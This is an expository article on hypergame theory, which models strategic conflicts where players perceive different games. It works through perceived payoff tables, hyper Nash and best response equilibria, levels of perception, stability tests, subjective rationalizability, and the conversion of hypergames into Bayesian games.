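# Hypergames: strategy when players hold different models of the game, and when they contest its rules

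## What game theory assumes about shared knowledge of the game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide too, as in price wars, arms races, strikes and auctions. Each party therefore has to think about what the others will do. Hypergame theory extends this study to conflicts in which each player acts on their own view of who is playing, what moves exist and what everyone wants, and these views may clash. Peter Bennett, later a management scientist at the University of Strathclyde, proposed the idea in 1977 in "Toward a Theory of Hypergames". A related subject is conflict in which players try to change the rules as well as choose well within them.

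### The parts of a game

Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, give the usual definition of a game in which all players choose once and at the same time, as a set of players with a set of actions and a utility function for each player. An outcome is a combination of actions, one from each player. Each player's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, called the player's payoff. Sometimes only the order of the payoffs matters, and they then express a preference order, which ranks the outcomes from best to worst. In that case, payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 400, 3, 2 and 1.

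*Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) uses an arms race between two nations as its example. Each nation either arms or disarms. In each cell below, nation A's payoff comes first and nation B's second.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is an action that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the opponent. If B disarms, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by disarming. Arming is A's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy for A, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this table is for both nations to arm. Each then gets 2, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both disarmed. Game theorists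 call any game with this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each cares about the whole stream of payoffs. The central result about such games is the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough and can foresee no last round, then any average payoffs that the game can produce, and that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player, can arise in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In the arms race, for instance, each nation could disarm for as long as the other does and arm forever after the first breach. A nation that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 from then on, instead of 3 every round, so it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If each round counts for a fraction δ of the one before it, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), so the threat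 deters a breach whenever δ is at least one half.

### Seeing the same table

In the single-round arms race, nation A did not need to know anything about B, because arming was A's better choice whatever B did. This is a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A prefers mutual disarmament to getting ahead, so that its 4 and its 3 change places. A's best response is now to disarm if B disarms and to arm if B arms. A therefore has to work out what B will do, which depends on what B wants and on what B thinks A wants.

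Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, described a series of expectations with no natural end. A player's first-order expectation is a belief about the other player's payoffs, and the second-order expectation is a belief about the other player's first-order expectation. Game theorists had mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the payoff table is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chaib-draa (2001), in *Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments*, states the assumption more plainly as "all the players see the same game".

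Sasaki and Kijima note that common knowledge of the game and of everybody's rationality implies only that players choose "rationalizable" actions. These are best responses to some belief that a player could hold while still taking the others to be rational. Predicting a Nash equilibrium requires a little more than this already strong assumption.

Players can also know the same game without seeing every move. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, but they all know what is in the deck, the order of betting and which hand beats which. In Harsanyi's terms, they have complete but imperfect information. Information is incomplete when a player doesn't fully know the game itself: the payoffs, the available strategies, or how much the others know.

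Players who are wrong about each other's preferences can both end up worse off. In Chaib-draa's example, two companies can each cooperate with the other or attack it. Each ranks peaceful coexistence first and an unanswered attack of its own second, but wrongly believes that the other ranks these two in the reverse order. If the other company did have those preferences, attacking would be its dominant strategy, so each company expects an attack. The best response to an attack is to attack, so both do, and both get their third choice out of four.

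An analyst who modelled the two companies with the arms-race table would have predicted the same result but been wrong about the cause. In that table, each side attacks because it gains by attacking whatever the other does. Chaib-draa's companies attack because of a misunderstanding, and he complains that people usually leave this possibility out when they apply the prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters in practice because better information might resolve a misunderstanding, while a real temptation to attack would require enforcement. Information alone might not be enough, because mutual attack is still a Nash equilibrium even when both companies know the true preferences. A company that stops attacking while the other continues gets its worst outcome. Chaib-draa reaches cooperation by adding a rule that players aim for an outcome everybody ranks first when there is one.

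Players can also differ over which actions exist. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a match of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not recognise scissors as a move. To that player, paper looks unbeatable, since it beats rock and draws against itself. The player therefore chooses paper and loses to scissors, even though the reasoning was sound given the moves they recognised. The survey compares the case to the best-known hypergame study, of the fall of France in 1940.

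People who studied real conflicts were unhappy with the standard theory well before hypergames. In the late 1950s Kenneth Boulding, Anatol Rapoport and Thomas Schelling all found that it had too little sociology or psychology in it to describe how parties to a conflict behave. Trencsenyi (2025) places Bennett's proposal in this line of criticism, alongside the charge that heavy abstraction removes the social setting and creates a gap between theory and use. A narrower complaint is that the theory assumes all parties perceive the same game. Bennett and Tait (1993), in *INTERACT*, note that parties to one dispute may see different outcomes as possible, misread each other's preferences, or disagree about who the relevant parties are. Chaib-draa goes further and holds that such differences seem to be the rule in real life. He offers no count to support this, and one would be hard to produce.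 But even if such differences are rare, a model that uses a single table for all parties has no place to record them.

### From misperceived payoffs to hypergames

Adams and Luce (1956) made the first attempt to drop the assumption, two decades before Bennett. In *The Determination of Subjective Characteristic Functions in Games with Misperceived Payoff Functions*, they called it "highly unrealistic" that each player correctly perceives everyone else's payoffs, and they allowed players to be wrong about them. They were mainly interested in coalitions. Game theorists describe the strength of every possible coalition with a "characteristic function", and Adams and Luce gave each player a subjective one, which describes how strong that player believes each coalition to be. To measure it, they proposed asking players which coalitions they prefer. If the answers satisfy the standard axioms of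 utility theory plus one more, a simple transformation of the resulting utilities gives the function. They also outlined an equilibrium theory, but conceded that two strong assumptions severely limited its value. Their model allowed players to misperceive only payoffs, so it did not cover a player who was unaware of an action or of another player.

Harsanyi addressed a wider problem. He thought it "a major analytical deficiency" that game theory had confined itself almost entirely to complete information, when participants in economic, political and military affairs so often lack it. In one of his examples, neither of two competing firms knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other has found out about its own. To avoid an endless series of expectations about each other's expectations, he supposed that chance first draws each player's private characteristics from a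 probability distribution that all the players know. The players may still be ignorant of much about each other, but they agree on which characteristics are possible and, in the main version of the theory, on their probabilities. That version therefore still assumes common knowledge, but of the distribution rather than of each player's actual characteristics.

Bennett instead gave each player a separate game and called the collection a hypergame. He and Tait later wrote that these games "need have nothing in common". The model uses no probabilities, and in its simplest version an ordinary player is certain that everybody is playing the game they see. Richer versions, with several levels of perception, allow players to suspect otherwise. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003) reports Bennett's 1980 argument that real players, unlike Harsanyi's, are not Bayesian, meaning that they do not work out an opponent's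 preferences by assigning probabilities to the alternatives. In *Hypergame Analysis in E-Commerce*, Leclerc and Chaib-draa (2002) are unsure that Harsanyi's model applies to real cases because its probabilities are subjective. That seems a weak reason to prefer hypergames, since an analyst who writes down what one government believed about another's aims is also making a subjective judgement. Bennett's objection is stronger, at least where someone has failed to imagine a possibility and so could hardly have assigned it a probability.

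Hypergames had a practical purpose from the start. Kovach and colleagues describe how analysts first applied them to past military conflicts, where the result was known and the confusion had cleared. The analysts reconstructed the game each side thought it was playing and showed that moves that looked irrational to the opponent made sense within that game. In *The arms race as a hypergame*, Bennett and Dando (1982) applied the approach to a conflict still in progress. They set out simple alternative models of the arms race that reflected the different perceptions of the nations involved.

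By the 1990s Bennett wanted to help people who had a decision to make. He and Tait built INTERACT, software that an analyst could use to build models on the spot with a client, usually one party to a dispute. They kept the word "game" off the screen because it suggests triviality, and winners and losers. Their worked example is the quarrel between Russia and Ukraine over the Black Sea Fleet. It has four actors (the two states, the high command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, and the forces serving in Ukraine) and links to other disputes over nuclear weapons and Crimea. Bennett and Tait drew it from newspaper accounts and made no strong claims for it. They wanted to show the procedure, in which the analyst and client choose one actor, set out the issue as that actor sees it, and then try different assumptions about how the others see it. A client can tell the analyst much more about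 its own aims than about anyone else's.

Analysts doing this sort of work prefer rankings to numerical payoffs because, according to Trencsenyi and colleagues, it is difficult to assign precise values to real outcomes. An analyst may be fairly confident that a government would rather keep a fleet than share it, and would rather share it than fight for it, but few would defend the claim that sharing is worth 0.6 times as much as keeping. Bennett and Tait warn more generally that the more one tries to put into a model, the more data it needs and the harder it is to test.

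Rankings are enough to find best responses and Nash equilibria in a table like the one above, but not to evaluate random play, which requires average payoffs and therefore real numbers. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, and the only solution is for each player to pick at random with equal chances. The calculation that disarmament can last when δ is at least one half also requires numerical payoffs, because it treats the step from 3 to 4 as exactly as large as the step from 2 to 3. Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima later brought numerical payoffs and random play into hypergames in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*, and they observe that the earlier literature had dealt only with rankings.

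### Different models and disputed rules

The discussion so far concerns players who hold different models of the game. People easily confuse this with a second problem, in which players fight over the rules. The rules of a game fix who the players are, what each may do, in what order they move and how their actions lead to outcomes. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, counts a lack of common knowledge of the rules as one form of incomplete information, so standard theory already includes the case of a player who does not know the rules. In that case the rules are already settled, whereas in a rule contest the players' own actions will help to settle them. Players may therefore fight over the rules even if they understand each other perfectly.

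Leclerc and Chaib-draa describe a small example of a rule change, taken from the computer scientists Wu and Soo. Two prisoners each stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, each loses 1. If only one confesses, the confessor loses nothing and the other loses 10. If both confess, each loses 8. Both then leave a deposit of 1.1 with a trusted third party, who returns it only to a prisoner who stays silent. A lone confessor now loses 1.1, so silence is the better response to a silent partner. The deposit changes the game itself rather than correcting a prisoner's mistaken belief about it. Wu and Soo call the new game free of the dilemma, which slightly overstates the result. If both confess, each now loses 9.1, which is still less than the 10 a prisoner loses by staying silent alone, so mutual confession remains an equilibrium. A deposit of more than 2 would remove it. Somebody also has to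 propose the deposit, set its size and get the other to accept it, and a contest over the rules would begin there.

Both questions arise when one player sees a possible rule change that the other has not thought of. The change is then missing from the other's perceived game, and the first player can either propose it openly or bring it about before the other has a response ready.

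## The formal model: perceived games, levels and predicted outcomes

A simple hypergame consists of a set of players and one perceived game for each of them. Sasaki and Kijima write it as H = (I, (Gᵢ)), where I is the set of players who actually take part and Gᵢ is the game that player i sees. Each Gᵢ is an ordinary game that lists the players i has noticed, the actions i thinks each of them has, and the payoffs i thinks each of them would get. G₁ therefore contains player 1's own payoffs and player 1's idea of player 2's payoffs. Bennett's original definition, which Chaib-draa restates, has the same structure but uses preference orders instead of payoffs.

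The perceived games may differ in any of these respects, except that Sasaki and Kijima require every player in Gᵢ to be a member of I. A player may therefore overlook a rival but cannot imagine one who does not exist, although the definition does allow imaginary actions. Trencsenyi and colleagues call it underperception when a player's perceived game leaves out something in the other player's game, and overperception when it adds something that the other's game lacks.

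The analyst decides whether player 1 misperceives player 2's payoffs by comparing player 1's version of them with player 2's own. The definition of a simple hypergame includes no true game against which to check both versions, so players cannot be wrong about their own preferences or about what they themselves can do. Some later models do include a true game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) derives each player's perceived game from a "base game" that an outside observer could write down.

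Each player also believes that their own perceived game is common knowledge. Only the analyst sees the whole of H.

### One player sees a prisoner's dilemma, the other sees chicken

Sasaki and Kijima open their paper with a small example. Player 1 chooses the top row (t) or the bottom row (b), and player 2 chooses the left column (l) or the right column (r). Player 1 believes that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the arms race described earlier:

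| G₁, as player 1 sees it | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **b** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Player 2 believes that it is a game of chicken, which takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve:

| G₂, as player 2 sees it | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **t** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **b** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In both tables, t and l are the cautious moves, and b and r are the aggressive ones. The players agree on who is playing, what each can do, and which two outcomes are best for each side. They differ only over which outcome is worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome is to be cautious against an aggressor, while in chicken it is a clash between two aggressors. G₁ shows player 1's real preferences, and G₂ shows player 2's. So player 1 would rather clash than give way, while player 2 would rather give way, and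 each wrongly assumes that the other has the same preference.

Predicting what they will do starts with the Nash equilibria of each table. G₁ has only one, (b, r), as in the arms race. G₂ has two, (t, r) and (b, l). In both, one player is aggressive and the other gives way. Sasaki and Kijima call an action a "Nash action" if it belongs to some Nash equilibrium of the player's own perceived game. Player 1's only Nash action is b, but both l and r are Nash actions for player 2.

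A hyper Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player takes a Nash action. Sasaki and colleagues credit the idea to a 1996 paper by Kijima. The example has two such equilibria, (b, l) and (b, r), which surprise different players.

At (b, r) the players clash. Player 1 expected this and gets 2, as expected. Player 2 chose r believing that player 1 would give way, and instead gets 1, the worst payoff in G₂. At (b, l) player 2 gives way to an aggressor, as in one of the equilibria of G₂, and gets 2, as expected. Player 1 expected r and a payoff of 2, but gets 4. Player 2 seems to player 1 to have blundered, because in G₁ player 2 gets 1 from l and could have had 2 by playing r.

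The two outcomes also differ in whether anyone would regret their choice. In a best response equilibrium, each player's action is the best response, in their own perceived game, to what the others actually do. Player 1's best response is always b. Against b, player 2 gets 2 from l and 1 from r, so l is best. The only best response equilibrium is therefore (b, l).

Another way to reach this result is to use the game that Sasaki and colleagues construct from each player's own payoffs, taking player 1's from G₁ and player 2's from G₂. In the example, its payoffs are 3, 3 at (t, l), 1, 4 at (t, r), 4, 2 at (b, l) and 2, 1 at (b, r), and its only Nash equilibrium is (b, l). When players misperceive only each other's payoffs, the best response equilibria are always the Nash equilibria of this combined game. Kovach and colleagues describe a related test, under which a hyper Nash equilibrium is stable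 only if it would still be an equilibrium without any misperceptions. (b, l) is stable by that test, but (b, r) is not.

Hyper Nash equilibrium is weaker than Nash equilibrium even when nobody misperceives the game. If both players correctly see a game of chicken, all four outcomes count as hyper Nash equilibria, including the clash, because every action belongs to some Nash equilibrium. The definition lets each player act on a different equilibrium of the same game, so some of the failures it predicts come from poor coordination rather than misperception. Best response equilibrium avoids this problem because it reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium when everyone sees the same game.

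Best response equilibrium also has a weakness, because it requires each player to respond correctly to the other's action but doesn't require either to have had a reason to expect that action. A larger example by Sasaki and Kijima includes a best response equilibrium in which each player gets 1 and believes that the other is losing 1. Each is satisfied with their own choice but would expect the other to change theirs, so neither would have predicted the outcome from their own table.

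### Random play

If one player's perceived game has no Nash equilibrium in definite actions, that player has no Nash action, so the hypergame has no hyper Nash equilibrium. Sasaki and colleagues prove that every finite hypergame has at least one if players may randomise. The proof is short. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in each perceived game, and taking each player's strategy from an equilibrium of their own perceived game gives a hyper Nash equilibrium.

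Their application is a customs check. A traveller who imports wine legally gets 9. A smuggler gets 15 if customs officers do not check and −35 if they do. The officers get 10 for leaving a legal traveller alone, 0 for checking one, −1 for checking a smuggler and −10 for letting a smuggler through. If both sides know these numbers, the traveller smuggles with probability 10/19, or about 53%, and the officers check with probability 6/50, or 12%.

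Each of these probabilities is the one that leaves the other side indifferent between its two actions, so a player's behaviour depends on what that player believes about the other side's payoffs. If the traveller thinks a check lowers the officers' payoff by 1.9 more than it really does, the probability of smuggling rises to 11.9/19, or about 63%. If the officers underestimate the gain from undetected smuggling by 2, they check with probability 4/48, or about 8%. Neither mistake changes anyone's ranking of the outcomes, so an analysis based on rankings would miss both effects.

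### A stricter definition

"Hypergame Nash equilibrium" also has a second meaning. In the survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues, it is an outcome that is a Nash equilibrium of every perceived game. The example has no such outcome, because the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is (b, r), while the only equilibria of chicken are (t, r) and (b, l). Trencsenyi later called this version "strong" and Kijima's version "weak".

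The strong version suits situations where misperception does no visible harm, because everyone can see the outcome as an equilibrium. It cannot describe a strategic surprise. If a player uses an action that the opponent has left out, the resulting outcome is missing from the opponent's table, so it cannot be an equilibrium there. Trencsenyi's reconstruction of the fall of France uses the weak version for this reason.

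Trencsenyi also works backwards, using a program that takes an outcome and searches for perceived games that would explain it. In one test, the outcome was mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and the program could give each player one of four attitudes: selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative. It found four perceived games in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Each player might hold any of the four, so 16 different hypergames can lead to this outcome. An analyst who sees two parties cooperate therefore learns rather little about what they believed. In one of the four games, where each player is cooperative and expects the other to be, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so perceptions that support cooperation do not guarantee it.

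### Levels of perception

In Sasaki and Kijima's version of the example, neither player suspects that the other sees a different table, so it is a first-level hypergame. At level zero, everyone sees the same game. At level two, at least one player realises that the games differ, and the analyst has to record what each player thinks the other sees.

G₂₁ is player 2's game as player 1 sees it. The last number identifies the player who holds the belief, so the subscript reads from right to left. (Trencsenyi and colleagues use the opposite order, so their G₁₂ is player 1's view of player 2's game.) Player 1's hypergame is H₁ = (G₁₁, G₂₁), and player 2's is H₂ = (G₁₂, G₂₂). The second-level hypergame is the pair (H₁, H₂).

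The effect of discovering how the other player sees the game depends on who makes the discovery. If player 1 discovers that player 2 sees chicken, player 1 still plays b, which is best whatever player 2 does, and player 2 may still choose either l or r. The discovery only helps player 1 understand why player 2 might play l. If player 2 instead discovers that player 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma, player 2 can work out from that table that player 1 will play b, and answers with l. This avoids the clash at (b, r), and player 2 gets 2 instead of risking 1. Player 1 gains more than player 2 does, because the payoff of 4 is now certain. An aggressive player therefore has a reason to reveal how they see the game.

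At level three, players have views about each other's suspicions. Player 1 might believe that player 2 sees chicken (G₂₁) and has realised that player 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma (G₁₂₁). Player 1 then expects l and plays b. If player 1 is right about all this, the outcome is again (b, l), but this time both players expect it.

The number of games grows quickly. Brumley gives it as pⁿ for p players at level n. Two players need two games at level one, four at level two and eight at level three, and three players need 27 at level three. Some of these games are repeats if players know their own views, since player 2's view of player 2's view is player 2's view. Sasaki omits these repeats in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (2014), which reduces the eight games to six.

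Most authors stop at level three or earlier. Fraser and Hipel, who developed much of the method, considered higher levels possible but unnecessary. Trencsenyi and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom reason more than three steps deep. Many applications stop below level three. *Foureye* (2021), which models how to deceive intruders in a computer network, uses only level one "for simplicity".

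### Preference vectors and stability

Fraser, Hipel and Wang, at the University of Waterloo, developed a way to analyse hypergames that needs no payoffs. As Brumley describes it, the analyst first lists each player's options, which the player can either take or leave. Ten options in total give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The analyst removes the impossible ones, such as a player attacking a place and withdrawing from it at the same time, and then ranks the remaining outcomes for each player from best to worst in a list called a preference vector.

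A perceived game then contains one vector for each player. These are the vectors for the example, with the best outcome first:

| | In player 1's game | In player 2's game |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's preferences** | bl, tl, br, tr | bl, tl, tr, br |
| **Player 2's preferences** | tr, tl, br, bl | tr, tl, bl, br |

The next step is to check whether each player would want to leave each outcome. An outcome that is stable for every player, each judging by their own perceived game, is an equilibrium of the hypergame, even if it isn't an equilibrium of any single perceived game. For example, (b, l) doesn't look like an equilibrium in player 1's column, because player 2 seems to have a good reason to leave it.

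The Waterloo analysts use several tests of stability, which differ in how far ahead a player looks. An outcome passes the Nash test if the player cannot move to a better one. It is sequentially stable if the player has a better move, but the opponent could answer every such move in a way that suits the opponent and leaves the player no better off than before. The "general metarational" test, from the mathematician Nigel Howard, also counts replies that would hurt the opponent. A "symmetric" version also requires that the player cannot escape the reply by moving again.

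Applied to the example, the tests give these results:

| Outcome | For player 1 | For player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **(t, l)** | Sequentially stable | Metarational only |
| **(t, r)** | Unstable | Nash stable |
| **(b, l)** | Nash stable | Nash stable |
| **(b, r)** | Nash stable | Unstable |

By the Nash test, (b, l) is the only equilibrium, as before. Sasaki and Kijima point out that best response equilibrium is mathematically equivalent to the Waterloo school's Nash-type stability for first-level hypergames. The sequential test also gives only (b, l), but it shows something about the peaceful outcome (t, l) that the earlier definitions did not.

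Player 1 would like to move from (t, l) to (b, l). In player 1's game, player 2 would then retaliate with r, because player 2 seems to prefer a clash to giving way. That would leave player 1 with 2 instead of 3, so player 1 stays at (t, l). Player 1 is mistaken, because the real player 2 would never retaliate. Player 2 makes the opposite mistake, expecting player 1 to give way to r when player 1 would in fact hit back, and so feels free to leave. With better information, player 1 would want to leave (t, l) and player 2 would not.

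If both players fear any reprisal, including one that would hurt the player who carries it out, then neither leaves (t, l). That outcome passes both of Howard's tests and becomes a second equilibrium beside (b, l). The prediction depends on how cautious the players are, as well as on how they perceive the game. Madani and Hipel recommend choosing the test to match the character of the players, and applying a range of tests when the analyst knows little about them. This is sensible advice, but a range of tests can also make almost any historical outcome look like a success for the model. The model has predicted an outcome only if the analyst chose the test before learning the result.

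Kovach and colleagues explain that a player cannot decide to leave an outcome that is missing from their game, so the method counts that outcome as stable for them. "Stable" here means only that the player had no plan for leaving the outcome, and they may still strongly dislike it when it occurs. Brumley's software marks an option that a player does not know about with a question mark, because its first version gave wrong answers when comparing outcomes with different lists of options.

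The sequential test has one clear advantage over the Nash test, which is that at least one outcome always passes it. According to Kovach and colleagues, Wang and the others showed this for hypergames of every level. Existence claims of this kind need care, however, and a more recent one had to be corrected. Later work in the Waterloo tradition draws a conflict as a graph, with outcomes as points and moves as arrows between them. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) extends this to players who disagree about which options are feasible, and includes computer-checked proofs. An earlier version of that framework claimed that a hypergame equilibrium exists whenever the players' views share a "safe core" of outcomes. The 2026 paper adds the condition that the conflict remaining after the model's restrictions must itself have an equilibrium.

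### Rationalizability instead of equilibrium

To solve a hypergame with several levels, the analyst usually fixes the number of levels, finds a Nash equilibrium in the deepest games, and works upwards, letting each player respond to the choice predicted one level below. Sasaki objects that even in a game that everyone understands, rational players are bound only to choose rationalizable actions, which need not form an equilibrium. Sasaki also argues that there is no good reason to stop at a particular level, because player 1's guess about player 2 depends on how player 2 thinks player 1 sees the game, and that depends on a further view below it.

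Sasaki's alternative assigns one action to every view in an endless chain: player 1's view of the game, player 2's view as player 1 sees it, player 1's view as player 1 thinks player 2 sees it, and so on. Each action must be a best response, in the game as that view presents it, to the actions assigned one level down. An action is "subjectively rationalizable" for a player if it can come first in such a chain. At least one such action exists if, at every level, each player's view of the game includes all the actions they believe other players see.

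Nobody can calculate an endless chain, so Sasaki proves a theorem that lets the analyst stop at a finite point. Suppose every game is the same from some view downwards. The person at that point believes that the game is common knowledge, which Sasaki calls "inside common knowledge". By the theorem, the subjectively rationalizable actions at that point are exactly the ordinary rationalizable actions of that game. To find them, the analyst deletes every action that is never a best response, then every action that is a best response only to deleted ones, and repeats until no more can be deleted. Above that point, the analyst needs only a best response at each step.

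Sasaki's worked case shows how much this can change. Player 1 has three actions, here labelled A, B and C, and player 2 has X, Y and Z. This is the game as player 1 sees it:

| G₁ | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 thinks that player 2 sees a slightly different table and takes it to be common knowledge:

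| G₂₁ | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium of G₂₁ is (C, Z), so under the usual method player 1 expects Z and answers with C, for a payoff of 1. But X and Y look at least as attractive to player 2, and both are rationalizable, because X is a best response to B, B to Y, Y to A, and A to X. Z is also rationalizable, because Z and C are best responses to each other. Since player 1 might reasonably expect any of the three, Sasaki finds the best response to each in G₁, which is B against X or Y and C against Z. Player 1 may therefore play B or C, but never A.

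The real player 2 sees something else again. Player 2 has never thought of C or Z, and sees this:

| G₂ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **B** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

Y is better for player 2 in both rows, so player 2 plays Y. If player 1 plays B, both get 3. If player 1 plays C, as the usual method predicts, player 1 gets 0. The equilibrium used to predict C depended on player 2 choosing Z, an action that has not occurred to player 2.

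Sasaki acknowledges that his approach makes vaguer predictions. In chicken every action is rationalizable, so in the earlier example the method gives (b, l) and (b, r), the same pair as hyper Nash equilibrium. His two objections also differ in practical importance. The theorem works only if the chain of differing views stops somewhere. Sasaki defends that assumption by arguing that people are unlikely to hold an enormous number of different games in their heads, but the analyst still has to decide where the chain stops. He also notes that treating his case as an ordinary two-level hypergame, with rationalizability in place of Nash equilibrium, would have given the same answer, so most of the improvement comes from dropping the assumption that people play equilibria.

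All these methods predict a single round of play. If player 1 chooses C, player 2 sees an action that was missing from G₂ and has to form a new view of the game before any second round.

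## Whether hypergames reduce to games with incomplete information

When Bennett proposed hypergames, Harsanyi's theory of players who do not fully know the game was already ten years old, and it has since become standard in economics. Defenders of hypergames therefore have to answer the objection that if an analyst can rewrite every hypergame as one of Harsanyi's games and get the same predictions, hypergame theory is at best a convenient notation. The two theories developed separately, hypergames mainly in operational research and systems engineering, and their relationship stayed vague until Sasaki and Kijima compared them in 2012. They found the objection largely correct as mathematics, but it is harder to defend when a player has never thought of a move.

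### Types and priors

In Harsanyi's theory, a player's type is a full description of what the player wants and believes. A firm's type, for example, includes its costs, its finances and what it knows about its rival. The game opens with a chance draw that gives each player a type. Everyone knows the odds of the draw, but each player sees only their own result, so the players have complete but imperfect information, as in poker.

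Games of this kind are called Bayesian games. A strategy in a Bayesian game specifies an action for each type the player might be. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's action maximizes its expected payoff, given its beliefs and the other players' strategies. In the earlier example of the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, suppose player 2 is unsure whether player 1 would rather clash than give way. If player 2 thinks the probability of this is above one half, player 2 does better by giving way, regardless of what the other type of player 1 would do.

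A prior is a probability distribution over types. A subjective prior contains the probabilities that one type assigns to the other players' types, and an objective prior contains the probabilities with which combinations of types actually occur. Priors are consistent if each player's subjective probabilities can be derived by conditioning the objective prior on that player's type. Most economists assume consistency. Harsanyi's main result depends on it, because without it no Bayesian game is equivalent to the original situation.

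### Rewriting a hypergame

Sasaki and Kijima summarise Harsanyi's argument in three steps. First, if one player does not know that another is in the game, the analyst adds the missing player to the unaware player's table with only one available action, "non-participation".

In the second step, if a player has left out an action that another player could take, the analyst adds it and gives whoever uses it a payoff so low that they would never choose it. Harsanyi argued that, for the purposes of game theory, an action a player cannot take is equivalent to one the player will never choose.

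Everyone's table now has the same players and actions, so the tables can differ only in payoffs. In the third step, the analyst turns each player's possible payoffs into types.

Sasaki and Kijima apply this to a game in which player 1 can choose a, b, c or d and player 2 can choose p, q, r or s. Player 1 has not noticed s, and player 2 has not noticed d. After the second step, player 1's perceived game has an extra column:

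| G₁, extended | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | k, −∞ |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | k, −∞ |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | k, −∞ |
| **d** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | k, −∞ |

Player 2's has an extra row. Its first column is s, the action that player 1 has not noticed:

| G₂, extended | s | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | −5, 0 |
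| **b** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **d** | −∞, k | −∞, k | −∞, k | −∞, k |

The hypergame doesn't specify what player 1 would get against s, so the conversion puts the same arbitrary number, k, in every row.

Each player then has two types, one for each table, and each type is certain that the other player sees the same table. The real player 1 sees G₁, and the real player 2 sees G₂. The other two types, a player 1 who sees G₂ and a player 2 who sees G₁, exist only in the opponent's beliefs.

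In the original hypergame, the Nash equilibria of G₁ are (a, p) and (b, q), and the only Nash equilibrium of G₂ is (b, q). Player 1 may therefore play a or b, while player 2 plays q, so the hyper Nash equilibria are (a, q) and (b, q). The converted game has exactly two Bayesian Nash equilibria. In one, the real player 1 plays a and expects the phantom player 2 to play p, while the real player 2 plays q and expects player 1 to play b. The actual outcome is (a, q), and both real players get 0. In the other, both types of player 1 play b, both types of player 2 play q, and the real players get 2 each.

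Sasaki and Kijima prove that this match holds for every simple hypergame. An outcome is a hyper Nash equilibrium if and only if the converted game has a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which the real types take the same actions. Each type is certain that its opponent sees the same table, so its average payoff is its payoff in that table. The two types that see G₁ must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of G₁, the two that see G₂ must play one of G₂, and each pair includes one real type.

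For best response equilibrium, Sasaki and Kijima use the objective prior, which gives probability 1 to the combination of real types. Every best response equilibrium of the hypergame then matches a Nash equilibrium of the converted game. The reverse is guaranteed if every player knows of all the other players and all their actions, which is not the case here. The hypergame has two best response equilibria, (b, q) and (c, r). The conversion adds (d, s), in which each player uses the action that the other has missed. Player 1 gets the filler payoff k in every row against s, so any action is a best response to it, and the same is true of player 2 against d. (a, s) therefore also qualifies, since s is player 2's best response to a, although Sasaki and Kijima don't list it. Both additions depend on the filler, so they are not evidence of how the players would behave.

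The converted game also has inconsistent priors. The real player 1 is certain of facing a phantom that never appears under the objective prior. A coin toss that decides whether both players see G₁ or both see G₂ would fit the beliefs of all four types, but it would give zero probability to the situation the players are actually in. Hypergames are therefore Bayesian games only in a broad sense, which drops Harsanyi's assumption that everyone knows the odds of the draw that assigns the players' types. Harsanyi mentioned a way to handle inconsistent priors, which he credited to Reinhard Selten. It treats each type as a separate player, who chooses a strategy in advance and gets a payoff only if a lottery selects that type to play.

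Some authors overlook the broad sense. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) studies players who have received a wrong table and do not suspect it. It argues that Bayesian games cannot capture this situation, because Bayesian players "know that they do not know" and misinformed players do not. This is true if the priors are consistent and allow for the real situation. But a type can be certain of something false, as the real player 1 is in the example.

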